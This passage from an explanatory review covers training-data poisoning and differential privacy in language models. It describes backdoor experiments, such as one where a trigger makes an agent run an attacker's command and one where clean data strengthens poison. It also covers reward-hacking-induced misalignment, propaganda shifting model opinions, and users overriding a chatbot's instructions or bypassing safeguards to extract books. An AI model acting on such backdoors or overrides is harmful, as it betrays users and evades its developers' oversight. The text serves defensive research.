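In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. In another experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text, which slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor from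 the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot.

### A backdoor that survives clean training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous backdoor. Their models were *agents*, which carry out tasks on a computer, and the backdoor made them issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages: examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks whose results a computer could check.

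The researchers used two kinds of trigger. The ordinary one was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request. The rare one was a string of unusual symbols that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. They drew 32 responses for each of about 1,000 prompts. The table gives the results after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

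| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts where at least one of 32 responses contained the command | Share of all responses that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single response from the largest model contained the command about half the time, so 92.7% is not the success rate for one attempt. The researchers prefer the higher figure because an attacker may get many attempts and need only one success.

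Larger models were more vulnerable on average, even though all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. But results varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% of prompts for the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger.

Clean training made the backdoor work more often. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked on 30% of prompts before the clean stages, 92% after the first and 92.7% after the last. The backdoor did not work reliably until the model had learned the format of an agent's conversations. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

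This attack used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents contained. In one run with the largest model and the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. The command then appeared for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. So an amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish had only a small effect on this more complex behaviour, at least after clean training.

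### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 lists without a single German word. A copy of the original model never answered in German after fine-tuning on these lists. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

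This method relies on an earlier discovery that a model can pass on a habit to another copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to the habit. But the clean data had a similar effect without such a hidden signal. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. They tested it on patched digits of other kinds. It classified 9.8% of them as 7, and this rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch.

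Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. The clean lists contain the task without the German habit, so the model learns to connect German with the name instead. With P poisoned and H clean examples, the share of the habit that appears in ordinary conversation with Michael is

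L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + rH))

Here r measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how hard it is to train the model to link German with the task, and c how hard it is to link German with the name. The researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%, and in the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the German answers to zero.

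These experiments show that the harm to an undefended model can rise as more honest users join, even though the minimum error in the EPFL theorem falls. Training a model on a new batch of data alone is a natural safety check, but a developer who relies on it could approve data that creates a backdoor in a larger mixture. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models, and nobody knows whether the same happens in pretraining.

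### Shifts in opinions

General shifts seem to respond differently to clean training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues wrote short passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing these passages, and measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring Boeing than to the same statement with the names swapped.

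When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning reduced this difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model started with almost the same difference but kept 7.4 points of it. So larger models kept less of the shift, whereas in the experiments by Hu and colleagues they kept more of the backdoor. This may be because clean fine-tuning uses ordinary conversations, which would show a general shift but do not include a backdoor's trigger.

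A larger quantity of one-sided text can have a lasting effect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, then applied standard English-language fine-tuning. When questioned in Chinese, a model trained on only 6,400 of these articles gave a more pro-government answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and random Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The original model had seen little Chinese, which probably made it easier to influence.

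The researchers also found that about 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents and were about 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models could complete between 3% and 10% of the distinctive phrases from such media that the researchers tried.

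Nine annotators compared a commercial model's Chinese and English answers about China and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of cases, according to Waight and colleagues. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The researchers later reported finding the same pattern with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, on the political science site Good Authority.

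These differences between languages could have other causes, since people who write in Chinese may simply describe China more favourably. The researchers acknowledge that no single piece of their evidence is decisive, and they think the influence so far has been unintentional. Still, the training experiment, the dataset and the results from the commercial models together are the best evidence that one-sided text shifts models' answers in everyday use. This evidence also supports the EPFL authors' broad view of the problem, because a defence designed only to detect deliberate attacks would miss text written for human readers.

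### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, as cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was deliberately targeting AI models, and cited a Moscow-based propagandist who had said that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

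Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. On one day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

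The researchers attribute the citations of Pravda sites to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited these sites responded to narrow questions. Of those answers, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from questions the researchers had based on obscure Pravda stories. No answers to questions about widely debunked claims cited Pravda sites.

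The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing the full set. They also accuse it of counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. This last criticism is less convincing, because The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives separate figures for answers that repeated the claims (33.5%), debunked them (48.2%) or were inconclusive (18.2%).

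The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles can invent a story that no reliable outlet has covered and be the only source on it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create such a data void on purpose. Their results suggest that this kind of campaign would mainly affect people who ask about the invented story, and that few users would see it.

Neither study shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data. The EPFL theorems concern only training, but chatbots can also search the web while they answer, so a false claim may come from a page they have just found. Developers can fix that by removing the site from the search results, which is much easier than removing a claim that a model learned in training.

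### Filtering and tracing the training data

Developers already filter web text before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get through if somebody posted it in website comment sections. They replaced existing comments with poison in stored copies of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters of an open language model.

1. About 3.4% of the pages had comments.
2. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
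3. Filters for form, language and quality let through 5.5% of the remaining pages.

Multiplying these together gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page would reach the training data. To place 250 poisoned pages, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages. This may underestimate the effort, because some sites block automated comments. The inserted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

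The filters removed most of the poison, but pages with ordinary comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were not recognizing the poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the misleading claims.

A filter for poisoned documents would have to be almost perfect. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and the filter removes 97% of them, 300 remain, which is more than the simplest backdoor needs. The wording of the poison can also make it hard to spot. Hu and colleagues got their best results with documents that stated a false rule in ordinary prose, which worked on 92.7% of prompts. Documents that imitated an agent's conversations are easier to recognize, and they worked on only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues also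 cite work that El-Mhamdi co-wrote, in which the trigger does not have to appear in the training text.

Developers can instead exclude sources they distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model. Tilde blocked websites known for Russian propaganda but still found propaganda in the remaining text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. This kind of filter also removes honest writing on the same subjects.

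Other measurements confirm that lists of bad websites are not enough. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators examined 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too. The best language model did better, with an F1 score of 0.73, which combines the share of propaganda the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares are equal, the model misses 27% of the propaganda, and 27% of its alarms are false.

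Copied text is easier to trace by its wording than by the website it appears on. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. The researchers found the rest by looking for long shared passages, which requires a collection of the original articles. This method would not find new or thoroughly reworded claims.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates to identify material that users added later. Developers could apply these measures without deciding whether a text is true. But the measures exclude the user-generated data that El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider necessary for accuracy, and Graf and colleagues did not measure how much this would reduce accuracy.

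### Looking for backdoors in a trained model

A developer who has missed the poison can still look for the backdoor. Standard tests are little help, since the poisoned agents scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean ones 58.3%. Testers have to come across the trigger or something close to it, so their chances of finding the backdoor depend on how specific the trigger is.

The ordinary trigger in the agent experiments worked just as well with file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned examples, so a tester would only need to try one path of the right kind. Clarke and colleagues also had some success with an approximate trigger. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script, and on clean examples paired with a normal instruction. Under the cheating instruction, 15.7% of the model's answers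 to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. Under a similar instruction that did not mention cheating, the figure was 9.5%, compared with 5% for the model before fine-tuning.

A narrow trigger is much harder to find. The models in the 250-document study mostly behaved normally when the researchers tried phrases similar but not identical to the trigger. Theorists have also constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, although the attacker must control the training itself.

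Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions instead of searching for triggers. The attack succeeds only if the computer runs the command, whatever the trigger is. The owner can limit the agent's permissions, isolate it from the rest of the machine or require a person to approve risky commands. These precautions do not help when poisoning has shifted the opinions a chatbot expresses, because the harmful output is ordinary text.

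### Guarantees from many separate models

*Deep partition aggregation* provably limits the harm that poisoned documents can do. The developer divides the documents into groups, trains a separate model on each group and uses the models' most common answer. A document's group must depend only on the document itself, so that adding one document does not move any others. Each poisoned document can then influence only one model.

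Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. A poisoned document can at most move one vote from the first to the second, which reduces the lead by two. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same if the number of poisoned documents is less than

(v₁ − v₂)/2

The lead must be at least 501 votes to withstand 250 poisoned documents, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 501 models gives each about 520 million, which is enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer also has to run all 501 models for every answer.

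El-Mhamdi and colleagues predict this kind of trade-off. The guarantee also applies only to one question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a message is spam, and it does not show that the winning answer is correct. In open conversation, hundreds of models would rarely produce the same sentence, so there would be no clear winner. And 501 models would not be enough against a government whose articles appear in millions of documents.

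The method takes less compute in fine-tuning, where the datasets are small and a developer can start from a model that already writes well. But if all the models start from the same pretrained model, any poison in that model's training data can influence every vote.

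## Privacy guarantees and their cost in accuracy

Even if a developer kept all poisoned data out of the training set, they would still have to stop the model from revealing what honest people wrote. Differential privacy is the standard guarantee against this, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a large model cannot provide it and stay accurate. Since 2025, it has been possible to compare their argument with VaultGemma, a Google language model trained with differential privacy throughout.

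### Training text that models reveal

Researchers call it *extraction* when a model reproduces its training data. In the usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it outputs the next 50 exactly.

Average extraction rates can be very low. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. After fine-tuning, one model with 8 billion parameters reproduced 0.18% of passages when given their beginnings and 0.41% when given both ends. When the gaps were random, it restored 56% of the hidden tokens but reproduced only 0.37% of passages exactly.

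Some texts leak far more than the average. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but a direct request was enough for the other two. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered no more than 10% of the text.

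These results show that a company's safeguards do not reliably stop a model from reproducing text it has stored. A bestseller probably appears many times in the training data, so the results do not show that a model would reveal a home address that appeared there only once.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Let M(D) be the model that results from dataset D, and let D′ be the same dataset without one person's data. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set X of possible models,

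P[M(D) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ X] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In *user-level* privacy, D′ lacks everything that one person supplied. In *record-level* privacy, it lacks only one record, such as an email or a passage of text.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person's data was used. Ignoring δ, the table shows how certain the observer could become by studying the model.

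| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities (e^ε) | Highest certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 99.99997% |

The δ in the formula allows for rare failures. It has to be tiny, because a method that published the data of one randomly chosen person out of N would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/N.

Record-level privacy gets weaker when the same fact appears in several records. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a user who repeats a private fact five times, perhaps in emails, with ε = 3 for each. Each record's limit is e^3, and these multiply to a combined limit of e^15, or more than 3 million, which excludes almost nothing. They acknowledge that finer calculations give a better limit, but say that this limit also weakens quickly. The model may still not reveal the fact, but the guarantee no longer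 rules it out.

The EPFL researchers want ε to be much smaller than 1, and they criticize companies for choosing larger values, such as 14 in Apple's iOS 10. They also reject the common belief that *federated learning* is private by itself. People's devices compute the gradients and keep the raw data, but the finished model can still memorize that data.

A strong guarantee limits memorization. In the earlier example, a model labelled a rare bird correctly 95% of the time if the photograph was in its training data, and 10% of the time otherwise. With ε = 1, the 95% accuracy could be at most 27%, and with ε = 2, at most 74%. If accuracy on rare cases depends on memorizing them, private training must reduce that accuracy.

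### The lower bound for private averages

The privacy theorem in the EPFL paper adapts a result by Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*. As in the poisoning theorem, N users supply vectors with d coordinates and a length of at most Δ. For every method of estimating the mean with user-level privacy, some set of vectors leads to an expected squared error of at least the order of

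dΔ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴)

times a factor that grows as ε and δ shrink.

An example shows why the number of coordinates, d, matters. If d is 10¹², N is a billion, and every coordinate of every user's vector is +1 or −1 at random, then each vector has a length of √d, or a million.

1. An observer who knows one person's vector multiplies it by the published average, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products.
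2. If that person took no part, the products mostly cancel out. The total is typically within about √(d/N), or 32, of zero.
3. If the person did take part, every coordinate of the average contains a billionth of their own value. This adds d/N, or 1,000, to the total, so the observer can recognize them with near certainty.
4. To hide the person, the developer can add random noise that shifts the total by about 1,000. Noise of size t in each coordinate shifts it by t√d, so t must be about 0.001.
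5. Over all 10¹² coordinates, noise of this size has a length of about 1,000. The squared error is therefore about 10⁶.

This matches the formula without its logarithm, since dΔ²/N² is 10²⁴/10¹⁸ = 10⁶. The natural logarithm of 2d is about 28.3, and dividing by its fourth power, about 640,000, reduces the bound to about 1.6.

The larger figure is correct here. The logarithm comes from a theorem about vectors in any symmetric convex shape. The vectors in the EPFL paper lie in a ball, and for that case Kattis and Nikolov also prove a bound without the logarithm. El-Mhamdi and colleagues could therefore have stated a stronger result.

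Their version also omits the condition that Kattis and Nikolov's bound for a ball applies only to methods whose typical error is at most a tenth of the radius. Without this condition, the formula can fail. With 100 users and 10¹² coordinates, it gives a squared error of about 155Δ², but a developer who ignores the data and always answers zero reveals nothing about anybody and has a squared error of at most Δ².

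### How harmful the error is

A simple method comes within a constant factor of the bound for a ball. The developer computes the average and adds bell-shaped noise to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of cΔ/N, where

c = (0.5√ε + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, c is about 7.3. In the example, the noise is then about 0.0073 in each coordinate and 7,300 in total.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow as √d, so they simplify the bound to about d²/N². They conclude that accuracy requires the number of parameters, d, to be far below the number of users, N. A model with trillions of parameters cannot meet this condition, because it has at most a few billion users.

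Whether an error of 7,300 matters depends on the length of the true mean, but this conclusion treats any error much longer than 1 as too large. If the users' vectors mostly point the same way, the mean may be almost as long as Δ, which is a million here, and the error is less than 1% of the mean's length. The developer then needs only √d to be far below N, which is a much weaker condition. If the vectors mostly cancel out and the mean has a length of 1,000, the error is about seven times as long as the mean. Gradients tend to cancel out more as training approaches the best model, so noise does the most damage late in training.

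Privacy noise is also less dangerous than poison of the same length, because poisoners can put their whole error into one direction, while random noise spreads over all of them. In the example, the noise shifts the average by only about 0.0073 in any one direction.

Noise in most directions may not matter. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) examines this question for convex losses, for which some known error bounds grow with the number of parameters and others do not. Both can happen with a bowl-shaped loss, because noise of size t in every parameter raises the loss by t²/2 times the sum of its curvatures. With t = 0.0073 and a curvature of 1 in all 10¹² directions, the loss rises by about 27 million. If the curvature is 1 in only 1,000 directions and zero in the rest, it rises by about 0.03. Experiments are needed to determine which case a language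 model resembles, because the theorem about averages cannot.

### Private fine-tuning

Developers usually train neural networks privately with a method called DP-SGD. At each step, the developer clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, averages the gradients and adds noise. The gradients in the rent example were −16, −2 and −18, which average −12. Clipping at 10 turns them into −10, −2 and −10, which average about −7.3. The developer might then add noise with a standard deviation of 2. With three million flats, the same protection would need a standard deviation of only 0.000002, so private training works best with very large batches.

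Many developers apply this method only when fine-tuning on sensitive data, starting from a model already trained on web text without privacy guarantees. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, adapts a code-completion model to private code in this way.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, so the model can still reveal anything it memorized from the web. In *Position* (2022), published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini question whether anyone should call such a model private. They warn that the label could damage public trust in differential privacy. They also doubt that standard tests show how well the approach works for sensitive subjects, which public web pages may hardly cover. Since the largest models do not fit on people's own devices,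 users have to send their private data to an outside company, which could leave them with less privacy overall.

Private fine-tuning may also teach a model very little. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including articles on AI and science that were newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles from the titles alone, and another model checked each claim against the real article.

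On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning with ε = 16 raised it to only 33.8%. With ε = 8 the share fell to 31.6%, though that small drop may be due to chance. On science topics, the share rose from 52.1% to 56.1% without privacy and to about 53.5% with either value of ε. Both values are far too large to give strong guarantees, since e^8 is about 3,000 and e^16 about 9 million, yet the model still lost most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

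Five computer science students checked some of the AI articles by hand. Among the better ones, the sources supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. The private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn rather than leaving it out, possibly because noise spreads a model's probabilities over more words, including wrong ones.

### VaultGemma

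Google trained VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model, under differential privacy from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019. The VaultGemma team reported the results in the first three rows, and Ramesh and colleagues reported those in the last two.

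| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in its own articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in its own articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

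The team puts VaultGemma level with ordinary models from "roughly five years ago". Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods. Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, got 49.4% of its claims about AI right and 50.3% of those about science, but the version tested had twice as many parameters. VaultGemma did especially poorly on science, where it only matched GPT-2 even though its training data probably included those articles and GPT-2's could not have.

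The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. One sequence may contain several short documents, and a long document may fill several sequences. Google's team also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. Using the multiplication in the EPFL paper's example, the limit for seven copies is a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. A person whose illness is mentioned in many documents has equally little formal protection. To give a user-level guarantee, Google would have to know who wrote each passage.

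VaultGemma did much better in a practical test. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million samples of training text and compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. If the samples are representative, zero in a million means the true rate is very likely below about 3 in a million. Like the test of Apertus, this one would miss a secret that the model reveals in different words.

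VaultGemma shows that a language model with a billion parameters can be trained privately, but it also supports the EPFL researchers' weaker claim that privacy greatly reduces accuracy. It fits their rule about the number of parameters (d) and users (N) if each sequence counts as a user, since its 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, or nearly 13 for each parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 13 quadrillion tokens to keep the same ratio. By the researchers' estimate of how much people write, that is roughly what a billion people type in a century.

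### Scaling up private training

Private training also favours smaller models. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 different levels of noise. From the results, they predicted that the best private model for a given amount of computation would typically be at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Beyond a certain point, more computation hardly helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε.

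VaultGemma shows how large the difference can be. It trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, so it processed about 53 trillion tokens and saw each sequence about four times. The same computation could train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

The large batches kept the noise small. The length of the noise in each averaged gradient was about 4% of the maximum length that clipping allowed for a gradient. With the same noise added to a batch of 1,000 sequences, it would have been about 19 times that limit.

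Models trained with differential privacy have difficulty learning facts that appear only a few times. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total, for the model to learn it. With ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency.

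This experiment probably exaggerates the problem for large models. The dataset had only 30 distinct facts and a few hundred examples, so there was little data to average out the noise. VaultGemma was trained on billions of sequences and could answer some trivia questions even at ε = 2. Still, a training method can't always distinguish a secret from an obscure fact, so a guarantee that hides anything appearing only once in the data must hide both.

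### Secrets in other people's data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that even perfect user-level privacy would not be enough, because removing everything a person wrote does not remove what others wrote about them. For example, parents discuss a child's problems by email, rumours about a celebrity spread on social media, and a careless employee leaks a company's secrets. Medical data has the same problem because many illnesses are hereditary or contagious. Police identified the Golden State Killer through DNA from relatives, although the genealogy database did not contain his profile.

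A developer could protect such a secret by making the guarantee cover several people at once. If ten relatives write about a child's illness and each has user-level privacy with ε = 1, the combined ratio can reach e^10, or about 22,000. To lower the combined ε to 1, the developer has to give each relative an ε of 0.1, which requires nearly ten times as much noise by the formula for c. The developer also doesn't know in advance how many people will mention a secret.

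The researchers propose *correlated differential privacy*, which would account for what one person's data reveals about another. They cite two earlier works on the idea and call for training methods that meet this stricter standard, but do not offer one.

Any such standard has to separate secrets from general knowledge. If a model has learned that a disease is hereditary, people can use it to draw conclusions about any patient's children, including children nobody has written about. Blocking all such conclusions would also remove useful medical knowledge. Ordinary differential privacy avoids this problem because it guarantees only that a person's own data has little effect on the model.

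### Privacy and robustness together

A developer may need protection from poisoners and privacy leaks at the same time. Guerraoui, Gupta, Pinot and Stephan, who wrote the paper on large AI models with four others, studied this combination with Youssef Allouah in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. In their setting, n workers each hold m records, and up to f workers are Byzantine. The server follows the rules but may try to learn the workers' private data, so each honest worker clips its gradients and adds noise before sending anything, which gives a record-level privacy guarantee.

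They proved that the training error is at least of the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

ignoring logarithms. Here G measures how much honest workers' gradients differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is an extra cost of having both.

For large models, this extra loss of accuracy is small compared with the loss from privacy, which is d/f times as large. With a million parameters (d) and 100 Byzantine workers (f), that is a factor of 10,000. The proof also requires very strict privacy. With 1,000 workers and 1,000 records each, ε must be at most about 0.002, although the researchers say that a looser version of the bound would avoid this condition.

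The choice of aggregation rule matters more. With the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median, the known guarantees multiply the extra error by d, making it f times as large as the error from privacy alone. The researchers avoid this with a new rule, in which the server averages the group of n − f vectors that varies least in its most variable direction. For strongly convex losses, the resulting error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. But the server has to compare every possible group, and with 100 workers and 10 attackers there are about 17 trillion of them.

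The result is more encouraging than an earlier conjecture by Guerraoui and co-authors that combining the two protections was impractical because batches would have to grow with the number of parameters. However, *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a larger model still requires each participant to send more data, and that it loses accuracy unless ε or the number of participants rises.

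The conflict arises because the workers do not trust the server. When one organization holds all the data and only has to protect people from those who see the finished model, privacy and robustness can support each other. If a privacy guarantee limits one user to changing the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.01, then 100 poisoners can change it by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, ignoring δ. Conversely, *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) shows how to turn robust estimators into private ones.

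Not every robust method can be converted into a private one. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains that robustness guarantees usually assume something about how the honest data is distributed, while privacy has to hold for any data. Resisting outliers is also not enough for privacy, because a private method must hide ordinary users too. The EPFL result mainly concerns groups, such as hospitals, that want to train a model together without showing anyone their records. A company that trains a model on text it has already collected does not face the extra loss of accuracy in that result.

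## Tests, fine-tuning and filters in place of guarantees

Companies mostly protect their chatbots by testing the model, repairing the faults they find, training it further on better examples and adding rules and filters, rather than by using robust averages or differential privacy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call such measures "alchemical fixes", after a talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Their seventh premise is that none of these fixes gives a guarantee, meaning a proven limit on harm.

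### Five fixes and the objections to them

When the EPFL researchers were writing, testing was mostly done by people reading a model's answers, often after its release. They object that people can check only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, citing a 2017 Google figure that 15% of each day's searches are new. Small differences in wording can also mislead a tester. On YouTube, searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. TikTok removed posts with #StoptheSteal, a hashtag linked to the attack on the US Capitol, but missed #StoptheStealing.

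Case-by-case repairs may not carry over to other cases or to the next model. In 2018, after media coverage, developers corrected how translation software assigned genders to Turkish pronouns, which are gender-neutral. The same fault appeared in Hungarian in 2021.

The researchers accept that fine-tuning on reliable data reduces harm, but say it provides "little guarantee". A model may behave well in most settings but spread disinformation when prompted in an unexpected way. Fine-tuning can even make things worse. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents worked more often after clean training.

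A developer can also place instructions ahead of the user's prompt, telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Users have got round these instructions simply by asking the chatbot to disregard them. In a long conversation, the instructions could drop out of the text the model takes into account. A developer can prevent this by keeping the instructions in place and dropping older messages, but that does not stop users from asking the chatbot to disregard the instructions.

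The researchers are more hopeful about teaching a model which messages are sensitive. Such a model could remove private passages from the training data, including someone's secrets that other people wrote down, which differential privacy doesn't cover. But they know of no reliable way to train it. They think the main thing missing is a large, secure database of human judgments, which Tournesol tries to build.

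### What random tests can measure

The 15% figure is a weaker objection than it seems. A tester doesn't have to try every query, because a random sample of a day's queries includes new ones in the right proportion. As with the million samples in VaultGemma's test, a million random queries without a failure would mean the true failure rate is very likely below 3 in a million. That limit is useful even though, with a billion queries a day, it still allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

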